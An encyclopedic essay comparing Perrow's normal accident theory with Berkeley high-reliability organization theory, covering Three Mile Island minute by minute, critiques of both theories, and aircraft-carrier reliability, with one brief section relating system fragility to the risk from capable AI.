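# Normal accident theory and high-reliability organization theory: how fragile are complex systems?

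## The two theories and the question that divides them

Normal accident theory and high-reliability organization theory are two accounts of what happens when organizations run dangerous technology, such as nuclear reactors, chemical plants, airliners and weapons. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in 1984. He argued that some technical systems are structured so that small failures will occasionally combine in ways nobody foresaw, eventually causing a serious accident however careful the staff are. At about the same time, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts started a project at the University of California, Berkeley, to study how some organizations ran hazardous systems year after year with almost no serious failures. They called these high-reliability organizations, or HROs.

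The two camps disagree about whether a dangerous technology that has gone years without a disaster has done so because of good organization or because of luck that will run out. Other operators can learn from good organization, but if the reason is luck, it may be sensible to redesign the technology or give it up.

A clean record seldom settles the matter. Suppose that a plant has one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe in any year. It has a 96 per cent chance of running for forty years without one, and its managers will probably retire believing that they had mastered the hazard. If a hundred plants have the same odds, independently of one another, the chance that all of them avoid a catastrophe for forty years is about 2 per cent. Someone who studies one plant and someone who studies the industry could therefore reach opposite opinions about the same level of risk.

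### Some basic notions

A system is a set of parts, or components, that do a job together. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his theory, Perrow counts the operators, procedures, supplies and surroundings among the things that can fail, along with the equipment and its design. His everyday example, retold in Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, is a morning when someone has to get to an important appointment. The coffee pot cracks, and in the rush that follows the person locks the keys inside. The neighbour's car will not start. The bus drivers are on strike, so there is no free taxi either. The components are the pot, the keys, the car and the buses, and the system is the whole arrangement for getting out of the house and across town.

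Redundancy means having duplicate parts, people or channels that can do a task if the first one fails. The neighbour's car, the bus and the taxi were redundant ways of making the journey, but they were less independent than they looked, because the strike made both the buses and the taxis unavailable.

An accident disrupts the system as a whole: in the example, the person misses the appointment. A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. Suppose a driver dozes off, crosses the centre line and wakes in time to steer back. One passenger credits luck, because the road was empty, and another credits the rumble strip. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find the same ambiguity in the close calls with American nuclear weapons that the political scientist Scott Sagan collected. They could be evidence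 of good luck or of effective defences.

In the definition Leveson and colleagues use, risk combines the likelihood of an event with its consequences. A household that breaks a £5 glass every week loses £260 a year. A household with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a £260,000 fire loses the same amount on average. But only the fire could ruin a family, and most families facing those odds will never have one. Perrow and the Berkeley researchers are both concerned with rare and ruinous hazards like the fire, which people learn about slowly from experience.

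High-reliability organization theory has "reliability" in its name, but reliability is different from safety. Reliability is the probability that a part or system does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A kettle that boils water every morning for ten years but has an electrically live metal handle is reliable but unsafe.

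### How the two research programmes began

Perrow developed his theory in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which over half of a reactor core melted after four failures interacted. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, recalls being asked for a position paper on the accident. Until then he had explained organizations largely by who held power in them, but he decided that "something other than power was at work here" and looked for it in the structure of the plant. At the time, engineers and psychologists dominated safety research. The usual explanation for an accident was operator error or a single broken part, and the usual remedy was better training or another backup. Perrow's 1984 book, *Normal Accidents: Living with High-Risk Technologies*, questioned this approach.

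The Berkeley project began in the same year, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*; Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, says only that it began in the mid-1980s. La Porte was a political scientist who had flown for the US Marine Corps, Roberts a psychologist and Rochlin a physicist. Karl Weick, a scholar of organizations then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. Roberts recalls that a series of catastrophes with organizational causes had caught their attention, including the 1981 collapse of the Hyatt Regency hotel's walkways and the 1984 toxic gas leak at Bhopal in India. They looked for organizations that seemed likely to fail but had not, rather than studying those failures, and obtained access to US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and a Californian electricity company.

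The best known of their early papers, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), describes aircraft carrier flight operations at sea, which the group thought the most extreme of the activities it had seen. Rochlin and colleagues grant that Perrow's idea of accidents as "normal" in such systems "appears to be as well grounded in experience as in theory", and they ask why the carriers' crews did so much better than that idea would suggest.

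Sagan set the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He used formerly classified archives to compare both with the safety record of American nuclear weapons, and he judged Perrow's the better guide. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, credits Sagan with starting the debate and with its lasting labels, "optimistic" for the Berkeley view and "pessimistic" for Perrow's. In a 1994 exchange among the main participants in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management*, La Porte denied that the theories competed and called the Berkeley research a follow-up to Perrow's work, a connection Perrow rejected.

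Both programmes continued after that. In 1999, Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld reworked the Berkeley case studies into an account of "collective mindfulness", meaning habits of attention such as a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to simplify. Weick and Sutcliffe then wrote a book for managers, *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), and hospitals in particular took up the idea. Perrow also published a new edition of *Normal Accidents* in 1999, with an afterword on disasters since the first. Haavik (2021), however, in *Debates and politics in safety science*, calls the debate's core positions "remarkably stable" and still unresolved.

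### What Perrow claims

Perrow's claim applies to systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible ways. Tight coupling means there is so little slack that a change in one part forces a change in another before anyone can step in. Because no system is perfect, designers add alarms, buffers and backups. Occasionally, though, two or more failures, perhaps very small ones, interact in a way that gets past these safeguards and baffles the operators, and tight coupling lets the trouble spread. Perrow calls the result a normal accident or system accident, as distinct from a component failure accident, in which the failures follow one another in a sequence the designers had anticipated.

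"Normal" in this phrase means that unexpected interactions are inevitable given the system's characteristics, not that accidents are frequent. Perrow explained this "odd term", as he called it, in a 1984 passage that Word Spy's *normal accident* gives as the earliest use. He compared it with death, which is normal although each of us dies only once. In the encyclopedia article, he says that a normal accident may be "quite rare", and that component failure accidents are vastly more frequent and could be prevented.

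Perrow also does not count the *Challenger* space shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl or *Exxon Valdez* disasters as system accidents, because in his view designers, managers or workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. He later said the same of Fukushima. In 2012 he wrote that a normal accident is one "where everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the system fails anyway.

That condition is demanding, so the theory has few pure examples. Even Three Mile Island fits awkwardly, because Perrow thought that people at all levels of the company had not tried very hard to prevent accidents. He was alarmed by the possibility that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had tried hard. His central claim is therefore about well-run plants, but most of the accidents available for study happened in badly run ones, which makes the claim difficult to confirm. It is also difficult to refute,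 because Perrow can answer any accident-free record by saying that such accidents are rare and one has not happened yet.

Perrow also concluded that it is very hard for an accident to become a catastrophe. Bhopal killed somewhere between 4,000 and 10,000 people, but hundreds of chemical plants with the potential for a similar disaster had operated for decades without one. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad, but the other necessary conditions, such as the wrong wind and an unwarned population nearby, never coincided. He still thought that some systems could kill so many people that society should abandon them, shrink them, or rebuild them with simpler interactions and more slack.

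### What the Berkeley researchers claim

The Berkeley claim is primarily an observation that some organizations run hazardous technology at high capacity for long periods with far fewer serious failures than one would expect, and that their daily practice has features researchers can describe. The group added that these features help explain the record.

The HRO researchers originally used the term for an unusual kind of organization, one from which society demands performance without failure and which cannot rely on trial and error to learn, because the first error might be the last trial. They did not say that any organization can be made safe. Bourrier points out that they never counted NASA as an HRO, and she thinks people corrupt the label when they apply it to more or less any organization whose work is risky. The researchers also did not set out to give advice. "Making things work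 better was not the reason for our being there," Rochlin wrote in 1996. He regretted the name, since it suggested that the group had measured these organizations against some absolute standard, and would have preferred "reliability-seeking".

The weak point is that the group decided at the outset which organizations were highly reliable and then went to see what they did. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still "selects on the dependent variable", that is, chooses cases by the outcome to be explained. If every carrier crew trains constantly and has a good record, nobody can tell whether the training produced the record without looking at organizations that trained as hard and had accidents. So the evidence for what these organizations do is stronger than the evidence that it makes them reliable. Others have often stated the claim more strongly than the founders did. Leveson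 and colleagues, for example, summarize it as the assertion that organizations can avoid system accidents by creating the right behaviour and attitudes.

La Porte had some reason to call the two positions compatible, since much of what they claim is, once the overstatements are removed. Perrow can accept that good organization prevents a great many accidents, and the Berkeley researchers can accept that an aircraft carrier could still lose its flight deck. They disagree about what organization can do about surprises. Perrow argues that tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time to deliberate and only those at the top can see the whole system. He argues that complex interactions require decentralized control, because only the operators close to the trouble can make sense of it. He doubts that any organization can be centralized and decentralized at once. The Berkeley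 researchers' reply, as Haavik summarizes it, is that the organizations they studied come close, because leaders set the premises for decisions in advance and the people on the spot make the decisions in a crisis.

### Why the answer matters for AI

The damage a capable AI could do, acting on its own or on a person's instructions, depends partly on the AI and partly on how fragile the systems around it are. On a fragile-world view, a capable actor could cause a catastrophe with modest effort because power grids, hospitals and payment networks are already close to failure. On a robust-world view, society's systems would absorb most such attempts and recover. This is much the same disagreement as the one between Perrow and La Porte.

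Not all of Perrow's own evidence favours the fragile view. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he treated the Year 2000 computer bug as the "quintessential 'Normal Accident'" of the time, in the words of Princeton University Press's page for the book. When the date passed, many small systems failed, including cash machines and traffic lights, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow credited the huge repair effort beforehand, but he also concluded that the world "is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". A single plant may be tightly coupled inside and only loosely connected to everything else.

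Catastrophes are rare in Perrow's account largely because so many conditions have to coincide by chance, but an attacker can wait for the right wind or switch off the warning. Perrow took up deliberate attacks in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007). According to *Risky business* in Issues in Science and Technology, he compared them with industrial accidents and natural disasters by their consequences instead of their causes. He thought all three become worse when hazardous substances, the people living near them, and power over critical infrastructure are concentrated. The Berkeley researchers observed their carriers in peacetime, when nobody was trying to make the crews fail.

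## Interactive complexity and tight coupling: Perrow's argument that some accidents are unavoidable

Perrow's pessimism rests on interactive complexity and tight coupling, two properties that he believed a system keeps no matter who runs it. He did not distinguish them at first. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes systems whose parts are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", as though the two phrases meant the same thing. By his 1984 book he had separated them, because some systems have one property without the other.

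### The two properties

Perrow sorts the interactions among a system's parts into linear and complex ones. People expect linear interactions because they belong to the normal sequence of production, or can at least see them. Extracts from his book, reproduced in How We Learn Reading Room's *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), give the example of a crane operator who sees the hook failing while the load hangs over a boiler. Nobody planned for the load to hit the boiler, but anyone can tell what is about to happen, and a careful operator tries to avoid that route. Complex interactions are unplanned or unfamiliar, and people either cannot see them or cannot make sense of them in time.

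Perrow's example of a complex interaction is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi because the charts gave the wrong position and depth for the wreck. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat, and leaked past the seal around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engine, but they were close enough together for oil to get from one to the other.

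In his encyclopedia article, Perrow lists proximity as one sign of complexity. Another is a component that several others depend on, so that its failure disables them all. Subsystems may also feed one another, as when a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. Controls affect more than one process, staff learn the state of the plant from instruments instead of by looking, and nobody fully understands some of the physical processes. On an assembly line, by contrast, the stages are separate, and a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

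These are differences of degree. Perrow thought that linear interactions greatly outnumber complex ones in every system, including nuclear plants. He also distinguished complexity from sophistication, counting the manufacture of F-16 fighter planes as linear and a university as complex.

Coupling describes how much slack a system has in time and resources. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, there is one sequence and one method, and there is little spare material, equipment or staff. Buffers and substitutes exist only if the designers planned for them. A soufflé is tightly coupled because its steps have a fixed order, it must come out of the oven when it is ready, and it cannot be made without eggs. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise. A stew can wait on low heat and do without a carrot, and a university can find another teacher, teach its courses in a different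 order or retract a bad decision.

Perrow put the two properties on the axes of a chart and placed industries and organizations on it. These are some of his entries:

| | Mainly linear interactions | More complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport, continuous processing of drugs or bread | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, genetic engineering, military early warning |
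| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most other manufacturing, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research and development firms, welfare agencies |

Dams show why Perrow wanted both axes. When part of a dam gives way, the damage spreads and may be impossible to stop, but engineers understand what is happening. He therefore classes a dam burst as a component failure accident. He expects system accidents mainly where complex interactions and tight coupling occur together.

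Perrow also divided systems into four levels to describe how far a failure had spread. A part is a single component, such as a valve. A unit is a group of parts that work together, such as a steam generator. Several units form a subsystem, such as a reactor's secondary cooling loop, and the subsystems form the system, such as the whole plant. In the definitions that Leveson and colleagues quote, an incident is a failure whose damage stays within parts or a single unit, even if the plant has to stop. An accident is a failure of a subsystem or the whole system that damages more than one unit and disrupts output. A jammed valve that only closes a plant for a day is therefore an incident, but the jammed valve at Three Mile Island was part of an accident because it helped to destroy a reactor.

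### Three Mile Island, minute by minute

A reactor like the one at Three Mile Island has two loops of water. The primary loop runs through the core at such high pressure that the water stays liquid far above its normal boiling point. This water passes its heat to the secondary loop in the steam generators, and steam from the secondary loop drives the turbine. The core stays cool as long as the secondary loop carries heat away.

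At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the secondary loop stopped. According to Ohio University's *Book Review*, an account of Perrow's book written for a course, a leak of perhaps a cupful of water from the equipment that purifies the secondary loop probably triggered a false control signal that stopped them. The turbine shut down, as it should have, and the emergency feedwater pumps started.

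Those pumps were pushing against two valves that maintenance staff had closed two days earlier and not reopened. Two lights on the control panel could have alerted the operators, but a repair tag hung over one of them. *Who Caused Three Mile Island?*, an investigation in *Reason* magazine, attributes such tags to an order from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so a safety rule may have helped hide the closed valves. The operators checked that the pumps were running but took eight minutes to find the closed valves. The coupling here was tight because Babcock & Wilcox's steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes. Perrow gives 15 and 30 minutes for two rival designs.

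The heat could no longer escape, so pressure in the primary loop rose. Within seconds a relief valve opened to release some of the pressure, and control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. The core kept producing heat because fission products go on releasing it for days. The relief valve should have closed once the pressure came down, but it stuck open, and radioactive cooling water began to escape about thirteen seconds after the accident began.

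A light on the panel indicated that the valve was closed. The company had installed the light after the same valve failed once before at this reactor, but the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent. The operators could normally have checked by taking readings from the valve's drain pipe, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so the readings were unreliable.

High-pressure injection pumps then began forcing cold water into the primary loop, which was the right response to a leak. But as the pressure fell, steam bubbles formed in the core and pushed water into the pressurizer, a tank normally kept partly full of steam. The operators had no gauge for the water in the core itself, and they took the rising level in the pressurizer as a sign that there was plenty. Their training had taught them never to let the tank fill completely, because the steam absorbs shocks that could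 otherwise burst a pipe. About five minutes into the accident they cut the injection back. Interactive complexity contributed most to the accident at this point, because the instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators drew the conclusion that their training supported.

For more than two hours, the core lost water faster than the pumps replaced it. So many alarms were sounding that the operators switched some off, and the computer that printed the plant's readings fell an hour and a half behind. Then someone who had just arrived suspected the relief valve. About 140 minutes into the accident, the staff closed a second valve on the same line. A third of the coolant had gone by then. A chapter from the National Academies reports that the loss of water then stopped and the level in the core began to rise slowly. More than half the core had melted or was about to. That afternoon,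 hydrogen from the overheated fuel rods burned in the containment building and made the pressure spike. One operator testified that "we kind of wrote it off at the time" as a faulty instrument.

Perrow counted four failures: the loss of feedwater, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Three of them had happened before, and he thought the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone.

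### From one accident to a general argument

Perrow generalized from cases like this one, arguing that designers cannot foresee every way failures may interact. When an unforeseen interaction occurs in a tightly coupled system, the operators have no time to understand it before the damage spreads. Reorganizing the staff does not help, because complexity requires decentralized control, tight coupling requires centralized control, and no organization can supply both. Adding safety devices does not solve the problem either, since each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. An interactively complex and tightly coupled system will therefore have a system accident sooner or later.

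Simple arithmetic supports the claim about foresight. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible triples. An engineer who spent one minute on each triple would need more than a year of full-time work. Three Mile Island involved four failures, and checking all 3,921,225 combinations of four among 100 parts would take about thirty years at the same pace. A real plant has many more parts. Operators at Three Mile Island testified that it had one or two thousand valves alone, and that they expected to find one or two in the wrong position at times for no good reason.

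Most of these combinations are harmless, though, and designers do not have to examine them one by one. Many different failures lead to the same few dangerous conditions, such as a core without enough water, and designers can guard against those conditions whatever caused them. After the accident, American plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as poor core cooling, before diagnosing the fault. There are too many paths to an accident for anyone to list, but some defences do not depend on such a list.

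Perrow understated the difficulty of foreseeing accidents in one respect. His definitions assume that accidents begin with failures, but Leveson and colleagues object that accidents can also occur when every component works as specified. Counting failed parts would miss these accidents. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. As engineers expected, its legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. The programmers had been told to treat such signals as a sign that the craft had landed, so the software switched off the engines too early.

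The claim that operators have no time to understand fits Three Mile Island only in part. Nobody could have diagnosed anything in the first thirteen seconds. But the relief valve stood open for 140 minutes, and closing one other valve ended the leak. During those two hours, the operators misunderstood the problem. Perrow could reply that tight coupling still mattered, because they could not halt the heating while they thought, and each wrong step damaged more of the core. But even a tightly coupled plant left some room to improvise. To keep the coolant moving later in the accident, the staff used two pumps not designed to cool a core. One soon failed, but the other ran for days.

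### Who should be in charge

Perrow's dilemma about control follows from the two axes of his chart, interactions and coupling. A railway can have central control because its interactions are mostly linear. Little goes wrong if a university's departments act slowly or differently, so it can leave decisions to them. A nuclear plant needs both central control and local decision-making, and Perrow sees no clear solution short of a massive and inefficient redesign.

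Three Mile Island illustrates the trouble with central control, as the operators were following a rule in a situation that its writers had not imagined. But Leveson and colleagues point out that operators who used their discretion and ignored procedures have sometimes prevented accidents and frequently caused them. The information needed to distinguish the two cases usually becomes available only afterwards.

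They also point out that the dilemma largely disappears when the system has a safe state and anyone may put it there. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, but not order one. The aircraft flies round for another attempt, usually through empty sky, so the sailor doesn't need to understand the whole system to make that decision. The Berkeley researchers' answer to Perrow, that authority can shift to the people on the spot in a crisis, is most convincing in cases like this. A reactor is harder to make safe because the crew still has to cool it for days after shutting it down. At busy airports, even aborted landings have brought aircraft close to others taking off.

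### Whether safety devices make things worse

Others shared Perrow's view that safety devices can add danger. He cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who concluded that failures with a common cause result from "adding complexity to system designs". Engineers often add that complexity to prevent such failures. Three Mile Island provides several examples. The misleading light was a newly installed safety device. The staff distrusted the reactor's backup cooling system because it might leak, which was partly why the supervisor vented radioactive gas into the air. Even after the accident, a Babcock & Wilcox official was reluctant to recommend a gauge for the water level in the core, saying it would create other problems.

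Leveson and colleagues accept much of this but reject the conclusion. They consider duplicate parts and protective add-ons among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Designers can instead replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or shape plugs so that the wrong wires can't be joined, all without making the system more complex. Perrow's premise that safety measures add complexity is therefore weak when the design itself is changed, though it is sound for devices added to an existing design.

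Perrow himself describes such changes. He notes that the jet engine is simpler and more linear than the piston engine it replaced, and that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in narrow, separate lanes. He even allows that engineers may in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable. If so, accidents are inevitable only for a particular design, and only while people keep using it.

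### What "inevitable" amounts to

Complexity and tight coupling do not cause an accident by themselves. RVS's *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a discussion of an aviation example, points out that they are states of a system, and that only an event can cause another event. The triggering events are small failures. If each plant has a probability *p* of a system accident in any year, independently of the others, the probability of at least one accident in *N* plant-years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

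Suppose 400 reactors each run for 40 years, a total of 16,000 reactor-years. If *p*, the probability of an accident per reactor-year, is one in ten thousand, the probability of at least one accident is about 80 per cent. If *p* is one in a million, it is about 1.6 per cent. It is reasonable to call an accident inevitable in the first case, but not in the second unless the industry runs for many thousands of years.

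Perrow's distinctive claim is that good management cannot push *p* below some minimum in a complex, tightly coupled system. The formula itself applies equally to earthquakes and careless maintenance. The four premises suggest that the minimum is above zero, but they do not indicate how far above. In 1981 Perrow turned to the historical record, where he counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at American reactors. He expected about sixteen more over the next 400 reactor-years, or one every 25 reactor-years. But he included near accidents, and he did not say how many of them would come close to melting a core.

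The industry had too little experience with large reactors at the time to rule out a high rate of serious accidents. According to Ohio University's review, it had accumulated 500 reactor-years, but fewer than 35 of them came from plants as large as Three Mile Island. Even if the probability of a serious accident had been 8 per cent per reactor-year, there would have been about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in 35 reactor-years.

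### Is the chart right?

In a footnote to the 1999 edition, which Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow wrote that in drawing the chart he might have judged an industry's complexity and coupling partly from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. If air traffic control has few, the analyst assumes it "must" be fairly simple or loosely coupled and looks for evidence of that. A chart drawn this way would match the accident record even if the theory were false. Perrow saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity" and said that someone would have to test the scheme with more rigorous concepts and on systems he had not used. Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker later tried to do this with petrochemical plants.

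Leveson and colleagues think Perrow's chart does not match the accident record. Commercial aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the most dangerous quadrant, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining and manufacturing are in safer quadrants, yet mining has always been dangerous, and many oil refineries and chemical plants, which they count as manufacturing, have high accident rates.

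Perrow has a good answer to some of this. His chart lists chemical plants separately, in the same quadrant as nuclear plants, so their accident rates support his theory. The theory also concerns how many system accidents an industry has, which an overall accident rate does not measure. It does not predict that complex, tightly coupled industries will have the most accidents of all kinds. Miners, for example, die mainly in component failure accidents. But testing the theory then requires somebody to decide which accidents were system accidents, and people who disagree about the theory are likely to disagree about that too.

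The objection that a whole industry does not belong at a single point on Perrow's chart is harder to answer. Leveson and colleagues argue that complexity and coupling are features of particular designs, and Perrow's own figures support them. Some nuclear plants have steam generators that boil dry in two minutes, while others have generators that take half an hour. Perrow also reports that Canadian reactors are said to be more forgiving than American ones, which engineers had scaled up from a navy design. His single point for "nuclear plant" therefore covers a wide range of designs. Leveson and colleagues add that the chart leaves out what a system contains. A bakery and a refinery both transform materials, which Perrow regards as a source of danger, but only the refinery could blow up a neighbourhood, and it could do so even if its design were linear.

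### Was Three Mile Island a normal accident?

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory applies to a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are too ill-defined to show which ones. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he contended that even Three Mile Island, the theory's main example, did not qualify. He attributed the accident to management failures, particularly in passing on information, as other researchers had done for many other disasters.

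Perrow's 1981 article contains much of the evidence for that view. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor like the one at Three Mile Island. When the pressurizer level rose, the operators cut back the injected water, as the Three Mile Island crew would later do. The reactor was running at about 9 per cent of its capacity, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer who investigated wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with this equipment. His superiors pressed for the warning too, but the memo stalled for months in the customer service division. When an engineer met the responsible manager at the water cooler, the manager said something like "no problem" and hurried off, leaving the engineer unsure which problem he meant. The company sent out the warning after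 the Three Mile Island accident, nineteen months after the first memo.

An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had independently described the same trap, including the operators' mistake. His report reached the NRC in November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox the following April.

Perrow's main reply is that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. Utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of significant events every year, and the agency had no reasonable system for analysing them. The manager at Babcock & Wilcox denied that communication had failed. He had given the memo a low priority because other safety matters looked more urgent. The experts also disagreed about the right instruction, since some feared that continued injection would fill the pressurizer and break something. Perrow reports that the new instructions proved dangerous when another plant followed them a few months later,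 and were then revised to be closer to the old ones.

Another reply, from the encyclopedia article, is that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident, but nobody inspects the plants that had the same conditions and ran safely. Bad maintenance and unread memos were probably common across the industry. If so, they do not explain why this plant had a meltdown and the others did not.

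Perrow's point about hindsight is convincing for the leaking valve and the closed valves, which were a few faults among many. It is much less convincing for the Davis-Besse memo, because engineers had already singled out and explained the problem and were asking for a decision. People at two organizations had described the interaction in writing, so it is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Perrow's case still holds in that knowledge in one part of an industry does not reliably reach the control room where it is needed, but that is close to Hopkins's argument. Without Three Mile Island, the theory would have to rest on the smaller accidents in chemical plants, aircraft and ships that Perrow also thought fitted it.

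Hopkins's approach leaves more room for remedies than Perrow's. Understanding Society's *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) finds an implicit criticism of Perrow's pessimism in Hopkins's study of the 1998 explosion at a gas plant in Longford, Australia. Hopkins discusses "safety case" regulation, which requires a company to analyse its hazards systematically and set out how it will prevent or respond to them. Perrow also favours such efforts, but he expects them to reduce component failure accidents and not system accidents.

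### What Perrow would give up

In the last chapter of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow compared each technology's potential for catastrophe with what society would lose by giving it up. He wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he judged that their risks outweighed any reasonable benefit. He wanted to restrict marine transport and genetic engineering and put considerable effort into making them safer, since society either could not easily give them up or had good reason to want them. He would keep chemical plants, aircraft, mining, fossil fuel power stations and road traffic, which already corrected many of their own faults and could be improved further with modest effort.

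Perrow also thought it mattered who bears the risk. Operators choose their jobs and passengers choose to fly, but people who live near a plant have much less choice, and future generations have none. The later encyclopedia article therefore proposes that companies pay the full cost of their accidents, run smaller operations and move them away from cities. It also suggests decoupling them. Perrow writes that there is no engineering need for pools of spent fuel to sit on top of nuclear plants, where a power failure could set them off.

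These recommendations depend less on accidents being inevitable than his title suggests. He would keep aircraft, which he considered complex and tightly coupled, because a crash kills a limited number of people and the industry learns from it. He would give up nuclear power because the worst case is so bad and because he thought the alternatives were cheap. In 1981 he noted that nuclear plants supplied about 12 per cent of American electricity, and that other power stations had more than twice that capacity in reserve for peak demand.

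The alternatives also do harm. According to Ohio University's review, Perrow's definition of high-risk systems leaves out the greenhouse gases and toxic fumes from burning fossil fuels, because that harm is diffuse and results from normal operation. A country that closed its reactors and burned more coal would lower its risk of a sudden catastrophe, but air pollution could kill more of its people each year.

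## High reliability: what the Berkeley researchers observed and what they concluded

The Berkeley researchers approached Perrow's claim about the limits of good management by observing people whose dangerous work hardly ever went wrong.

### Whom they watched, and how

The group started with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson*, which also included people from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, and the Californian electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric. Roberts recalls that managers from all three organizations felt they faced the same problems. She adds that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value, because they depend on researchers already knowing roughly what is going on. The group relied mainly on watching people work and talking to them.

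By 1987 the researchers had followed the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, under four captains in all, from training off California to the South China Sea. Roberts had also observed the first sea trials of a third carrier, the *Theodore Roosevelt*. Rochlin and colleagues describe the total time spent observing only as "considerable time".

Accounts of the Pacific Gas and Electric study differ. Rochlin and colleagues list the management of its power grid. Roberts remembers the company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant as one of the original cases, while Bourrier reports that the group added the plant later.

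In each case the researchers studied part of a larger organization. A carrier's crew also has to navigate, handle weapons, and house and feed some six thousand people. Roberts later worried that by studying only a part, the team might have precisely solved the wrong problem. What the group learned about Pacific Gas and Electric's grid controllers and reactor operators, for example, did not apply to everything the company ran. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people, and Roberts lists the explosion among cases of organizations that failed to operate reliably.

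Perrow thought the researchers had grown too close to the people they studied and accused them of "going native". Their 1987 article in the *Naval War College Review* gives him some support. In it, the researchers thanked the Navy as a "gracious host" and warned against cutting the time that carriers spend practising at sea. But they also criticized the Navy, reporting that it was visibly reluctant to admit it was not ready until a situation was already dangerous.

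### Counting the failures that did not happen

Roberts (1990), in *Some Characteristics of One Type of High Reliability Organization*, proposed a test for whether an organization was highly reliable. She asked how many times it could have failed catastrophically but did not. If the answer was in the tens of thousands, the organization qualified.

Carrier landings suit this test well. An aircraft lands by catching a steel cable with a hook on its tail, and four engines below the deck absorb the pull. Separate teams set the engines by hand for each aircraft. An engine set for too heavy an aircraft can tear the hook out, and one set for too light an aircraft can let the plane roll off the end of the deck into the sea. In April 1987, while the researchers were aboard, the *Enterprise* made its 250,000th landing, so its crews had set the engines about a million times. The ship had no record of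 losing an aircraft to a wrong setting.

Experienced staff told the researchers that perhaps six or seven such serious errors had occurred in the whole American fleet over twenty years, from which the group estimated a rate of about one per million settings. At that rate, a ship has a 37 per cent chance of making a million settings without a serious error, so the *Enterprise* may have been no better than an average carrier. The fleet's rate is stronger evidence than the ship's record because it includes the failures, although it rests on people's memories.

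Nobody recorded the wrong settings that crews caught in time, because the Navy did not require reports of them. A count would have helped show how much the checking contributed to safety. If the crews corrected a thousand wrong settings for every one they missed, their checking must have prevented many crashes, but if they corrected hardly any, the people setting the engines were simply very accurate.

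La Porte's *The United States Air Traffic System* (1988) reports that American controllers handled aircraft 73 million times in 1980 without a mid-air collision. That was a favorable year. His table shows no fatal accidents on domestic airlines in 1980, but four in 1986, which killed 197 people. The long-term trend is more informative. Between 1940 and 1986, the rate of fatal accidents fell from 0.42 to 0.05 per 100,000 flying hours, even though controllers were handling about thirteen times as much traffic by 1980 as in 1945. Better aircraft and better-trained pilots must account for part of this improvement.

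Roberts's test is harder to apply to a nuclear plant, which does not perform thousands of separate operations that could each end in catastrophe. Someone could count days, hours or valve movements, and each choice would give a different answer. Diablo Canyon also had a short record, because it had been generating power commercially only since 1985.

Rochlin listed different criteria in 1993, which Roberts reproduces. Society must require the organization to be safe as a condition of continuing to operate, and also to deliver a high level of service. The organization cannot easily trade safety for output, and it is reluctant to learn by trial and error. Its staff have to manage a complex technology as events unfold, and outsiders will notice and criticize any decline almost at once. These criteria describe the demands on an organization and not its safety record, so an organization could meet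 all of them and still have a disaster, which would disqualify it under Roberts's test.

### How a carrier's crew works

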